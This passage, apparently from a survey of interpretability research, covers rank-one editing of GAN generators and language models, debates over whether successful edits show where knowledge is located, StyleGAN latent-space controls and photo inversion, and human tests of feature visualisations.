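A user specifies a rule with three gestures. In one example, the user gave horses hats:

1. Copy: mark a rider's helmet in one generated image. The layer's output there supplies the new values.
2. Paste: place the helmet on a horse's head in another image. The features entering the layer at that place are the keys to change.
3. Context: mark the heads of several other horses. Their features determine the direction $d$, and therefore which places the rule will affect.

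The calculation takes about eight seconds. The edited generator then produces hats on horses of different shapes and in different poses, although neither the training photographs nor the original generator's images included horses with hats.

Bau and colleagues measured three other edits on 10,000 images each. Two of these replaced the domes in a StyleGAN2 church generator, one with spires and the other with trees. The table gives the percentage of dome pixels that a segmentation network assigned to the target class after the edit, and the LPIPS distance between the original and edited images outside the domes. A lower distance means less unwanted change.

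| Method | Spires: pixels changed | Spires: change elsewhere | Trees: pixels changed | Trees: change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, limited directions | 92.03% | 0.02 | 48.65% | 0.03 |
| Same layer, any direction | 80.69% | 0.29 | 41.32% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 41.16% | 0.36 | 10.16% | 0.31 |
| Copying pixels onto matching places | 69.99% | 0.08 | 46.44% | 0.09 |

Editing only one layer accounts for much of the gain over fine-tuning, and restricting the direction of the edit accounts for nearly all of the reduction in side effects.

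A dome that became a flat roof would also count as a success in the figure for spires, because the segmentation network labels a spire as part of a building. Bau and colleagues also moved each image's vector $w$ halfway towards the average, a common way to get more typical images, so the results don't cover the generator's more unusual churches. Trees may have done worse because they are an odder replacement, but the tree edit had rank one and the spire edit rank ten, so comparing them can't show whether this is the reason.

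The third edit, which added open-mouthed smiles to a face generator's output, had a weaker effect. An attribute classifier labelled 78.37% of faces as smiling before the edit and 84.37% after. Fine-tuning all the weights raised this to 85.78% and copying pixels to 94.81%, but both changed the rest of the face far more, with LPIPS perceptual distances of 0.40 and 0.32, compared with 0.04 for the single-layer edit. When people compared pairs of images, they judged the fine-tuned face more realistic than the one from the single-layer edit only 8.7% of the time.

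### Watermarks and reflections

The church generator sometimes drew text like the watermarks on stock photographs, either across the middle of an image or along the bottom. Bau and colleagues compared ablation and rewriting as ways to remove it. For ablation, they marked the text in ten images, ranked the units by how active they were there, and set the top 30 or 60 to zero. For rewriting, they used the same ten images as context and took the new value from one image in which zeroing 30 units had removed the text. They then counted visible watermarks in 1,000 images.

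| Generator | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units zeroed | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units zeroed | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one rewrite | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing 60 units also began to distort the churches, while the rewrite left them almost unchanged. The rewrite therefore worked better than the ablation used to make its example.

The formula suggests why. At a position with key $k$, the update changes the layer's linear output by $\Lambda (d^T k)$, which is close to zero wherever the features do not match the watermark direction. Zeroing a unit removes everything it contributes, including what it adds to walls and sky. The watermark may therefore correspond better to a combination of activations than to a set of units. However, zeroing units might have worked better if they had been chosen by a search for causal units, as they had been for trees, instead of ranked by activity.

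The last experiment reversed the relation between windows and reflections. In kitchens generated by a progressive GAN, switching on the units for windows also brightened the reflections on tables some distance away. Bau and colleagues generated 15 kitchens, each with and without windows, and marked the reflections. They then searched for a rank-one change that would make the reflections dark with a window and bright without one. After the change, adding a window dimmed the table.

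They show this in example scenes and do not give a success rate. But the edit reversed a dependence instead of adding or removing an object, which suggests that the features entering the edited layer already distinguished tables in rooms with windows from tables in rooms without them.

### What a successful edit shows about location

Successfully editing a layer does not show that the generator stored the rule there. Suppose a small network has one layer that multiplies its input by 2 and a second that multiplies by 3, so that an input of 1 gives 6. Changing the 2 to 4 makes the output 12, and so does changing the 3 to 6. Since both edits work, the success of either one doesn't show that its layer was responsible for the original 6.

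A successful rewrite of the church generator supports two narrower conclusions. The features entering the layer must distinguish domes from most other things, or the edit would have changed those things too. The later layers must also be able to draw a spire from the new values. Several layers could meet both conditions.

Bau and colleagues chose layers by testing whether neighbouring positions work independently, rather than by first locating the rules. They rendered small patches of features in isolation and compared the results with patches cut from complete images. This test favoured the middle layers of StyleGAN2 and all layers from the fourth onwards in the progressive GAN. They edited layer 7 for churches and layer 9 for faces. For reflections, they tried every layer and kept layer 6 because it gave the lowest error. Without the errors for the other layers, it is hard to tell whether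 layer 6 was much better than its neighbours or only slightly better.

In *CreativeGAN*, Rashad, Ahmed and Heyrani Nobari (2021) chose their layers by eye. They trained StyleGAN2 on bicycle designs, automatically picked out unusual parts in the generated bicycles, and rewrote the generator to use those parts more often. Layer 6 gave the best-looking results for frames and layer 8 for handlebars. Rewriting the handlebars left the rest of the bicycle intact, but rewriting the frame often slightly distorted the wheels. Rashad and colleagues suspect that the generator does not represent frames and wheels separately. If so, the keys for frames and wheels would overlap, as in the example with three keys.

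### From pictures to classifications and facts

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, used the same update to correct image classifiers. One classifier often failed to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. The researchers replaced the road in a photograph of a police van with a snow texture, then edited one layer so that the features of snow received the value of ordinary road. The edit used only this example, but it also reduced errors on other types of vehicle. On 246 test photographs containing snow, it made only three correct answers wrong. With a second model, they gave the written word "iPod" the value of a blank area. The model then stopped classifying household objects as iPods when that word was stuck on them.

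In a larger test on synthetic changes such as wooden wheels, the edits reduced errors in classes other than those the examples came from, often by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning usually caused more errors in those classes than it fixed. The researchers again tried several layers and kept the one that worked best on validation data.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the method to language models as ROME (rank-one model editing). A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many of its layers contain a feed-forward network with two weight matrices, and ROME edits the second. Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. The key is the input to that matrix at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several contexts. A search finds a value that leads the model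 to answer "Paris". The matrix is linear, so the formula for $\Lambda$ above gives the update directly.

In tests on 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, it still gave the correct answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer scored 87.9% on paraphrases but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

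Meng and colleagues also located the facts independently, which the work on generators had not done. Their method, causal tracing, adds noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer answers correctly, then restores one internal state at a time to see which brings the answer back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Edits generalised best in the same middle layers, peaking at layer 18, and the researchers took this as confirmation of where the model stores facts.

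### Facts edited where they were not found

That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked individual facts, tracing 652 of them in the language model GPT-J and editing each at several layers. If a fact seems to be in layer 17, editing that layer should work better for it than for one that seems to be in layer 5.

The tracing results barely predicted how well edits worked. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be outside layers 4 to 9, yet editing layers within that range still changed them.

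The 94.7% figure needs careful interpretation because edits scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last. Much of the variation therefore probably comes from the last layer's failures, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship when they measured success on paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they used other editing methods.

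They also tried to make the two tasks more alike. The closest match came from editing the model to give the correct answer even when the subject was noisy, as in tracing. Tracing then explained a further 3% of the variation, still far less than the choice of layer. They conclude that tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model, while editing shows where a change can override it. Causal tracing may therefore locate that information correctly even though it is a poor guide to where to edit.

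### When almost any place will do

Wang and Veitch (2025) showed in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* how misleading a successful edit can be. Earlier researchers had made a language model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, which carry information between tokens. They had chosen the heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. When Wang and Veitch repeated the original, fairly simple edit, it worked much better on those heads than on random ones.

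Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were enough on their own, and none of the five distinguished true answers from false ones particularly well. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence of where a behaviour is located.

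Truthfulness is a broad tendency, so the result may not apply fully to a single fact or to domes. In both cases, though, the harder researchers search for an edit, the more its success reflects what a location can be made to do. Even a rank-one edit to the generator layer described above has 2,304 adjustable numbers in $\Lambda$.

Changing activations instead of weights does not avoid the problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proves that replacing a token's activations along one direction in a feed-forward layer always has the same effect at that token as some rank-one weight edit. In tests, the two changed the model's predictions almost identically. If the activation change works through a pathway the model does not normally use, as in the classifier Grant and colleagues constructed, the matching weight edit can have the same fault.

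Guo, Syed and colleagues partly defend localisation in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024). They agree that choosing components by their effect on the output, as causal tracing does, often works no better than updating the whole model. They instead looked for the layers that add a fact to the model's representation of the subject. For athletes, these were the layers where a simple classifier became much more accurate at identifying the person's sport. Edits limited to these layers held up better when the researchers asked the question as multiple choice, and when they retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested whether the other half came back.

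This suggests that where an edit is made affects how thoroughly it replaces a fact, even if a simple test of success cannot detect the difference. One could test the church generator similarly by briefly retraining it on one type of dome and checking whether other types also return.

### Edits as probes in 2026

The memory view remains standard for editing language models. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes the main methods as changing the second feed-forward matrix to store new key-value pairs. *SCAN* (2026) looks for facts in components smaller than layers and reports better results than earlier methods after 1,000 successive edits. Most editing work concerns simple facts, and *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that other kinds of knowledge may not be localised in the same way.

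There is also evidence that an inserted fact does not replace the original. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) decoded a model's intermediate layers into words as it completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and found the first sign of this answer at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the top answer at layer 24. The edited model gave the requested answer but computed it differently. This is a single example, but it fits the earlier finding that an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere.

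In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) use edits to search for relevant features rather than to confirm a location. They edit a fact, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and use an auxiliary network similar to a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activity changes most between the original and edited models. They then test these features in the unedited model. Over 24 edits, changing a group of features selected this way raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equally large group chosen by its influence on the answer. The two groups did about equally well at suppressing the old answer. The auxiliary network also became much less accurate on the edited facts, so some of the selected features may reflect its errors.

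## From 2020: channels, directions and real photographs in StyleGAN

Rewriting a layer's weights changes every image the generator makes afterwards. Most people who edit images with StyleGAN instead leave the weights unchanged and adjust the numbers that control each image. StyleGAN has several sets of these numbers, which researchers call spaces.

| Space | What one point in it specifies | Size in a 1024×1024 StyleGAN2 |
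|---|---|---|
| Z | The random latent code | 512 |
| W | The mapping network's output, which goes to every layer | 512 |
| W+ | A separate vector of the same kind for each of 18 layers | 9,216 |
| S, or StyleSpace | The scales that the layers compute from those vectors | 9,088 |
| Feature maps | The activations at every position in a layer | 32,768 for one 8×8 layer |

The first four sizes come from *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020). Each number in S is a style channel, the scale that StyleGAN2 applies to one channel of a layer for a given image. Of the 9,088 style channels, 6,048 scale the inputs to ordinary convolutions. The other 3,040 belong to small layers that convert feature maps into colours at each resolution.

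The larger spaces give an editor more freedom, but they contain more combinations that never occurred in training. StyleGAN's training sometimes mixed two codes in one image, but never 18 unrelated ones.

### A boundary between young and old faces

One way to find a control is to label many generated images and compare their codes. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, introduced this method as InterFaceGAN. They generated 500,000 faces with a progressive GAN and used a classifier to score each face for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. For each attribute they took the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and trained a linear classifier on most of them. The result is a flat boundary through Z, with codes for old faces on one side and codes for young faces on the other. If $n$ is the unit vector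 perpendicular to this boundary, moving along it should make a face older:

$$z_{\text{edit}} = z + \alpha n$$

The age boundary put 97.9% of held-out clear cases on the correct side, but only 75.3% of the remaining 480,000 faces, many of which were presumably middle-aged. Edits that moved a code more than about 5 units from the boundary produced a face that no longer looked like the same person. Hardly any Gaussian code lies that far out, because its signed distance from the boundary, $n^T z$, follows a standard normal distribution.

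Shen and colleagues assume that each attribute's score is proportional to the distance from its boundary, $s_j = \lambda_j\, n_j^T z$. Moving a distance $\alpha$ along the direction for attribute $i$ then changes the score for attribute $j$ by

$$\Delta s_j = \alpha\, \lambda_j\, n_i^T n_j$$

The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Because the numbers in $z$ are independent, this model also predicts that the correlation between two attributes in generated faces equals the same cosine, and the measurements come fairly close.

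| Attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The longer account, *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), reports similar correlations in the training photographs. Older men wore glasses more often than other people did, and the generator reproduced this pattern.

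The longer paper also measured how much each edit changed the other attributes. Moving 2,000 faces along the glasses direction raised the glasses score by 0.24 and the score for looking male by 0.37, so the edit changed apparent gender more than glasses, at least on the classifier's scales. The side effects were also asymmetric, since adding glasses raised the age score by 0.19, while ageing a face raised the glasses score by only 0.08.

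The linear model accounts for this asymmetry. The age direction raised the age score by 0.50, about twice as much as the glasses direction raised the glasses score. Multiplying each increase by the cosine, 0.38, gives predicted side effects of 0.19 on age and 0.09 on glasses.

To age a face without changing its gender, Shen and colleagues subtract the part of the age direction that points along the gender direction:

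$$n_{\text{age}} - (n_{\text{age}}^T n_{\text{gender}})\, n_{\text{gender}}$$

With a cosine of 0.49, the remaining vector has a length of 0.87. After rescaling it to unit length, an editor has to move about 15% further along it for the same change in age. In the paper's examples, the corrected direction made women older without making them look male.

### When right angles do not separate attributes

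StyleGAN's W separates attributes better than Z does, and almost all the boundaries in W are at right angles to each other. Under the linear model, editing one attribute should therefore leave the others unchanged. But making a face much older in W still added glasses, and subtracting the glasses direction from the age direction could not correct this because the two were already nearly at right angles. Shen and colleagues conclude that StyleGAN had learned an age direction that includes glasses.

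This shows that the linear model is incomplete in W. In the longer paper, Shen and colleagues suggest that codes in W follow a more complicated distribution than a Gaussian, so flat boundaries may be inaccurate. A boundary also describes an average over many codes. Age and glasses could be unrelated near the boundary and become linked only after a long move, which fits the similar results in W and Z for short edits.

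Some attributes overlap because they share visible features, not because the photographs are biased. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* points out that both ageing a face and making it smile can cause wrinkles. No choice of direction can therefore make age and smiling fully independent. Age and glasses don't share features in this way, since an old face without glasses is still an old face.

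Applying an edit to only some layers lets an editor turn a head without changing the inputs to the layers that set its colouring. When Shen and colleagues changed pose through all 18 layers, the pose score rose by 0.51, and changing only the first two layers raised it by 0.42. Smiles depended mainly on the third to sixth layers.

### Directions without labels

Labels limit the search to attributes that someone has thought of. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, instead looked for the directions in which codes vary most. They sampled many latent codes, computed $w$ for each and applied principal component analysis. This finds the direction of greatest variation, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, an edit is

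$$w' = w + Vx$$

where each number in $x$ works as a slider. A person still has to move the sliders and name what they do.

In every model the team explored, only the first 20 or so components changed the viewpoint or overall geometry. When they fixed the first eight components of a cat generator and randomised the other 504, the pose and camera angle stayed the same but the cat's appearance and the background changed. Fixing eight random directions instead preserved almost nothing. Applying a component only to certain layers often gave a cleaner edit. For example, one component mixed head rotation with gender, but mostly turned the head when applied only to the first three layers.

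In *SeFa*, short for semantic factorisation, the directions come from the weights. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, start from the first calculation that uses the code, $y = Az + b$. Moving the code by $\alpha n$ changes $y$ by $\alpha A n$ whatever the image, so they look for the unit vector that the weights amplify most:

$$n^* = \arg\max_{\lVert n \rVert = 1} \lVert A n \rVert^2$$

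The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^T A$ with the largest eigenvalues. If $A$ triples the length of (1, 0) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, SeFa picks (1, 0) first. For StyleGAN, $A$ contains the weights that turn $w$ into scales, stacked for all the chosen layers. The calculation takes less than a second and needs no generated images. *OptGAN* (2022) points out that SeFa is roughly principal component analysis of the weights, while GANSpace applies the same analysis to the codes.

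Both methods favour large variations, which need not be the ones a person wants to control. SeFa found no separate direction for glasses in the progressive GAN. The closest was its gender direction, which raised the gender score by 0.55, the age score by 0.46 and the glasses score by only 0.09. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses change too little of the image to rank highly. SeFa is also limited because $\lVert An \rVert$ measures the change at the first step, which later layers may amplify or suppress.

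Large components can also combine several attributes. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that GANSpace's edits could be highly entangled. They got better results with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions rather than those with the most variance.

### Finding the channels for hair and ears

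Wu and colleagues looked for controls among single style channels. They first tested whether attributes correspond to individual numbers more closely in S than in the other spaces. They sampled 500,000 codes, scored the resulting faces with 40 classifiers and kept the 31 attributes that were common enough to test. They then trained models to predict the attributes from the codes, using only the clearest examples.

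A space scores high on disentanglement if each number helps predict only one attribute, and high on completeness if one number is enough to predict each attribute. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions. All three scores have a maximum of 1.

| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

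W and S contain nearly the same information about the attributes, but S separates it better by attribute. A separate test with a different vector in each layer gave disentanglement scores of 0.54 for W+ and 0.63 for S. Since these scores measure prediction, a channel could count towards them merely because it varies with an attribute, as the sky unit does with trees.

The next test changed the channels themselves, at least by tiny amounts. To find out which part of the image a channel affects, Wu and colleagues did the following:

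1. Generate an image and use backpropagation to compute how strongly each cell of a 32×32 grid responds to a small change in the channel.
2. Label the cells with a segmentation network.
3. For each class, such as hair, mark the most responsive cells until they cover the same area as the class. Count how many of them lie inside it.
4. Divide this count by the square of the class's area, and record the class with the highest result.
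5. Repeat for 1,000 images. Keep the channel if the same class wins in most of them and the runner-up wins at most half as often.

This improves on IoU for dissection because the gradient measures a channel's effect on the image rather than where the channel is active. But dividing by the squared area strongly favours small regions. Suppose that 240 of the 300 most responsive cells lie in the hair, which covers 300 cells, and 5 of the 10 most responsive lie on an ear, which covers 10. The hair scores 240/90,000, or 0.0027, and the ear scores 5/100, or 0.05. The method labels this an ear channel, although it mostly affects hair.

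| Generator | Channels tested | Channels with a local effect | Commonest regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 (30.9%) | Clothes, hair |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 (15.3%) | Windows, wheels |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 (7.8%) | Bed |

Most of these channels were in the middle layers. None of the 3,040 colour-conversion channels in the face generator had a local effect. Even when the researchers disturbed them with noise 15 times their usual variation, only colours changed.

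Some local channels had specific effects. For example, separate channels controlled whether an ear was visible, what shape it had and whether it wore an earring. Others had no obvious meaning. Wu and colleagues judged that between four and ten of the ten most localised channels for each region of the face images made a meaningful change. They acknowledge that their judgements are subjective.

To find a channel for a chosen attribute, they compared the style channel values of 1,000 faces that had the attribute with the average over all generated faces. A channel ranks highly if its values for those faces differ from the average by a large and consistent amount. They then checked the top 30 channels for each of 26 attributes by eye. For 16 attributes, at least one channel controlled the attribute on its own, and for 14 of these the top-ranked channel did. Gender, black hair and grey hair had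 only one such channel each. The other ten attributes, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", had none.

These single-channel edits changed other attributes less than InterFaceGAN and GANSpace did when all three methods changed the target attribute by the same amount. But the comparison covered only gender, grey hair and lipstick, so it provides little evidence about attributes like youth, which had no single channel to compare.

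### What a direction leaves unexplained

Moving along a direction in W changes thousands of style channels at once. A direction for age shows how the codes of older faces differ from those of younger ones, but not which parts of the generator produce the wrinkles. Each style channel belongs to a particular feature map, so a researcher can inspect that map and follow its weights into the next layer.

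Channels are also arguably more natural units of the network than the individual numbers in $z$. Rotation does not change the Gaussian distribution of $z$, so one could rotate all the codes, adjust the first weights to compensate and get the same images. The individual numbers in $z$ therefore have no special meaning. This does not work for the channels of a convolutional layer, because the nonlinearity acts on each channel separately.

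However, a style channel controls only how strongly a feature map contributes across the whole image. If raising the channel's value enlarges an earring, the feature map still determines where the earring goes. Bau and colleagues could place a door at a chosen position by overwriting activations, but rescaling a feature map does not allow this.

A direction may describe an attribute like age better than a single channel does. Ageing changes skin, hair and the shape of the face, and the generator may well spread these changes over many channels. If so, it would be a mistake to search for one age channel, just as it is a mistake to search for a single unit that produces all the trees.

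### Why W+ copies photographs better and edits them worse

All these controls need a code, which generator inversion has to find for a photograph. The 512 numbers in W can rarely reproduce a photograph closely, and early attempts often produced a face that no longer looked like the same person. Searching in W+, where each layer has its own vector, gets much closer to the target.

The same freedom makes the result harder to edit. In W, the mapping network supplies every vector, and all layers receive the same one. A search in W+ can choose vectors that the mapping network never produces and combine them in ways that never occurred in training. The resulting code may reproduce the photograph, yet adding the age direction may work poorly because that direction was derived from ordinary codes.

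Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in S. Searching there gave the most accurate reconstructions, followed by W+ and then W, but edits looked most natural in W and least natural in S. S has slightly fewer numbers than W+, and the architecture suggests that it still reconstructs better because W+ cannot vary all 9,088 scales independently. At some middle resolutions, one W+ vector of 512 numbers sets 1,024 scales, while near the output 512 numbers set only 64. Across all layers, W+ can vary at most 7,040 scales independently.

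Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, designed an encoder called e4e to stay closer to W. For an image $x$, it outputs one vector and a set of offsets:

$$E(x) = (w,\; w + \Delta_1,\; \dots,\; w + \Delta_{17})$$

Training starts with all the offsets at zero and introduces them one layer at a time, with a penalty on their size. A small discriminator also learns to tell the encoder's vectors apart from outputs of the mapping network, which pushes the encoder to produce vectors like those outputs.

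To test whether this worked, Tov and colleagues trained the same encoder with and without these constraints.

| Measurement on faces | Without constraints | With constraints (e4e) |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between the layers' vectors | 324.76 | 20.18 |
| Distance from the true code of a generated image | 364.51 | 57.67 |
| LPIPS distance from the photograph | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| People who found the reconstruction more realistic | 43.67% | 56.33% |
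| People who found the edited image more realistic | 14.33% | 85.67% |

So e4e copied faces less accurately, but people strongly preferred its edited versions. The 87 participants showed similar preferences for its edited cars (81.67%) and horses (86.50%). They judged only realism, so these figures do not measure whether the edit made the requested change or kept the person recognisable. FID gave the opposite ranking for edited faces, at 62.46 without the constraints and 81.08 with them. Tov and colleagues argue that FID cannot measure realism separately because inaccurate copying also worsens the score.

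They also tested whether an edit could be undone. They encoded a photograph, edited the code, generated the new image, encoded that image and reversed the edit. A perfect encoder would recover the original code. For faces, the average distance from the original code was 54.67 without the constraints and 22.32 with them. Part of this improvement may reflect scale, since e4e's codes also lie much closer together.

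Moving gradually from an unconstrained code towards e4e's code for the same photograph made the copy less accurate but the edits more realistic. There was no sharp border between editable and uneditable codes.

### Fitting the generator to one photograph

Another option is to keep an editable code and change the generator until it reproduces the photograph. Bau, Strobelt and colleagues had done something similar for their painting tool by adjusting activations in the later layers. They avoided changing the weights directly, arguing that this made the generator too sensitive to small changes in its input.

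Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021), in *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, found that direct changes to the weights could work if they started from a suitable code. Their method first searches W for the code $w_p$ that comes closest to the photograph. It then keeps this code fixed, as a pivot, and trains the generator's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPIPS}}(x, G(w_p; \theta)) + \lambda\, \lVert x - G(w_p; \theta) \rVert^2$$

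The whole procedure took less than three minutes per photograph. The results below are for 1,000 faces. A face-recognition network measured identity similarity, where higher is better. All the methods used the same pose edit for the rotation column.

| Method | LPIPS | Identity similarity before editing | Rotation from the pose edit | Identity similarity after turning 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
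| Search in W | 0.40 | 0.80 | 15.0° | 0.75 |
| Search in W+ | 0.34 | 0.85 | 11.2° | 0.77 |
| e4e | 0.40 | 0.75 | 14.6° | 0.72 |
| Pivotal tuning | 0.09 | 0.90 | 14.9° | 0.78 |

Pivotal tuning kept the responsiveness of W and copied the photograph far more accurately. It reproduced face paint and hands, which the other methods missed. But its lead over W+ in identity similarity shrank from 0.05 to 0.01 when the head was turned by 10 degrees. Some of what the tuning learned from the photograph apparently did not carry over to other poses.

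Tuning also affected other images. After Roich and colleagues fitted one generator to 12 people, faces generated from unrelated codes showed artefacts and changed identity. Adding a term that penalised changes to images from other codes almost eliminated both problems.

The tuned network is a different network, which matters when studying generators. If it can reproduce a painted face that the original could not, this shows what a small amount of training added, not that the original could draw face paint. StyleGAN2 has about ten times as many weights as a 1024×1024 colour image has numbers, so a close fit to one photograph is not surprising. In a search for objects missing from a church generator's output, tuning could restore the tourist in front of the cathedral and so hide the omission that inversion had revealed.

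Directions found in the original generator still turned heads and changed smiles after tuning changed its weights. To identify what the original contributes, a researcher could apply the same edit to $w_p$ in both networks. Changes that appear in both, such as head rotation, are better evidence about the original than details that appear only after tuning.

### Real photographs in 2025 and 2026

Editing photographs with StyleGAN still requires choosing between W and W+, and between an encoder and a search. The system in *Advancing Facial Stylization through Semantic Preservation Constraint and Pseudo-Paired Supervision* (2025) uses an encoder into W so that it can process faces in real time. For reference images it uses a slower search, because it can store the resulting codes and reuse them.

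Much of the work on real photographs now uses diffusion models, where inversion means finding the starting noise from which the model reproduces an image. Researchers are still working on how to do this well. *ResetEdit* (2026) compares its approach with seven earlier inversion methods, across three editing systems and nine kinds of edit, and reports more accurate and robust starting points.

Better inversion does not separate attributes that the model has learned together. *SAEdit* (2025) inverts a photograph, then uses a sparse autoencoder to edit the features of the text prompt. The method can gradually make a person look older or laugh while keeping the face and background recognisable. But adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green turned it into a cartoon. The paper attributes such failures to strong priors in the underlying model. The beard edit resembles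 InterFaceGAN's glasses edit, although the model and method are different.

### Controls and explanations

Subtracting the gender direction from the age direction gives better control to someone who wants to change only age in an image. Someone studying the generator also needs to know about the side effects. The uncorrected direction describes the generator more completely, because it shows that age and gender are linked in the images the network learned to make.

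Failed edits can be informative for the same reason. Härkönen and colleagues found that their wrinkle control aged adults but had no significant effect on a child's face, and their lipstick control did little on male faces. Making a car look sportier also put it on an open road, perhaps because advertisements photograph sports cars that way. These results show that a direction's effect depends on the rest of the image, which a few successful edits would not reveal.

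An edit is reasonable evidence about a generator if the weights are unchanged, the altered code stays within the range of normal use, and the edit also works on codes that were not used to find it. Many InterFaceGAN edits in Z meet these conditions, and they support the claim that the generator arranges faces by age along roughly one direction. They do not explain how the generator draws an old face. A local style channel comes closer to an explanation, because it identifies a component and the part of the image it affects. To show that the generator normally uses an earring channel to draw earrings, a researcher would also have to lower the channel's value in many faces that already have earrings and count how many earrings disappear.

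Pivotal tuning changes the generator's weights, so an edit made afterwards is a way to control the image, but it can't be taken as an explanation of the original network until someone has repeated it there. A search in W+ keeps the original weights, but an edit to its result may depend on a combination of vectors that the generator never normally receives.

Some edits explain a network other than the generator. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) trained a linear map from the last hidden layer of an image classifier to the W space of StyleGAN-XL, a version that covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They changed one classifier unit at a time, converted the altered activations into a W code and measured what changed in the generated image, such as the area of an animal's eyes. If the eyes grow, this suggests what the classifier unit represents, but it does not identify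 the part of StyleGAN-XL that generates eyes.

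## From 2021: testing whether explanations describe what a unit does

An image or label that explains a unit should help someone predict what the unit will do. Researchers had published synthetic images to explain units for about a decade before they tested whether the images helped people predict the behaviour of units in the middle of a network. Nearly all tests of this kind use networks that take images as input, mostly classifiers, so they support conclusions about generators only by analogy, which is closer for some results than for others.

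### Guessing which photograph excites a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested units of the classifier Inception V1. They made synthetic images with a popular version of activation maximisation that uses hand-made penalties instead of a generator. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it very little, and had to choose which of two new photographs, taken from opposite ends of the unit's range, activated it more.

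Guessing would be right half the time, and participants who saw no examples did little better. Participants were right in 82% of trials when they saw synthetic examples and 92% when they saw photographs from the ImageNet collection, which Borowski and colleagues had included as a simple baseline. They also answered faster with the photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 participants instead of ten, accuracy was 72% with synthetic examples and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one exciting image and no unexciting ones, accuracy fell to about 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph.

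Borowski and colleagues argue that the test should use natural images because people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on them. This is their reply to the concern that the comparison unfairly favours photographs, which naturally resemble the photographs in the question. They also found that experts did no better than lay people, and that units picked for their clear visualisations were only slightly easier than random ones.

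Synthetic images are also supposed to separate causes from things that merely occur together. Photographs of dogs nearly always contain both eyes and faces, whereas a synthetic image might show that a unit needs only the eye. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit. They covered part of each with a square patch, placed to reduce the activation as much as possible on one copy and as little as possible on the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more.

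| Help or strategy | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| No examples | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, alone, blurred except for one patch, or mixed with synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Always choosing the copy whose main object is less covered | 63% |
| Always choosing the copy whose patch hides less contrast | 63% |

The last two rows show rules that ignore the unit. Synthetic images improved on these rules by only four points and were no better than photographs at revealing causes. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants, so inattention probably doesn't explain the low scores. However, a square patch is imprecise and may cover several features at once.

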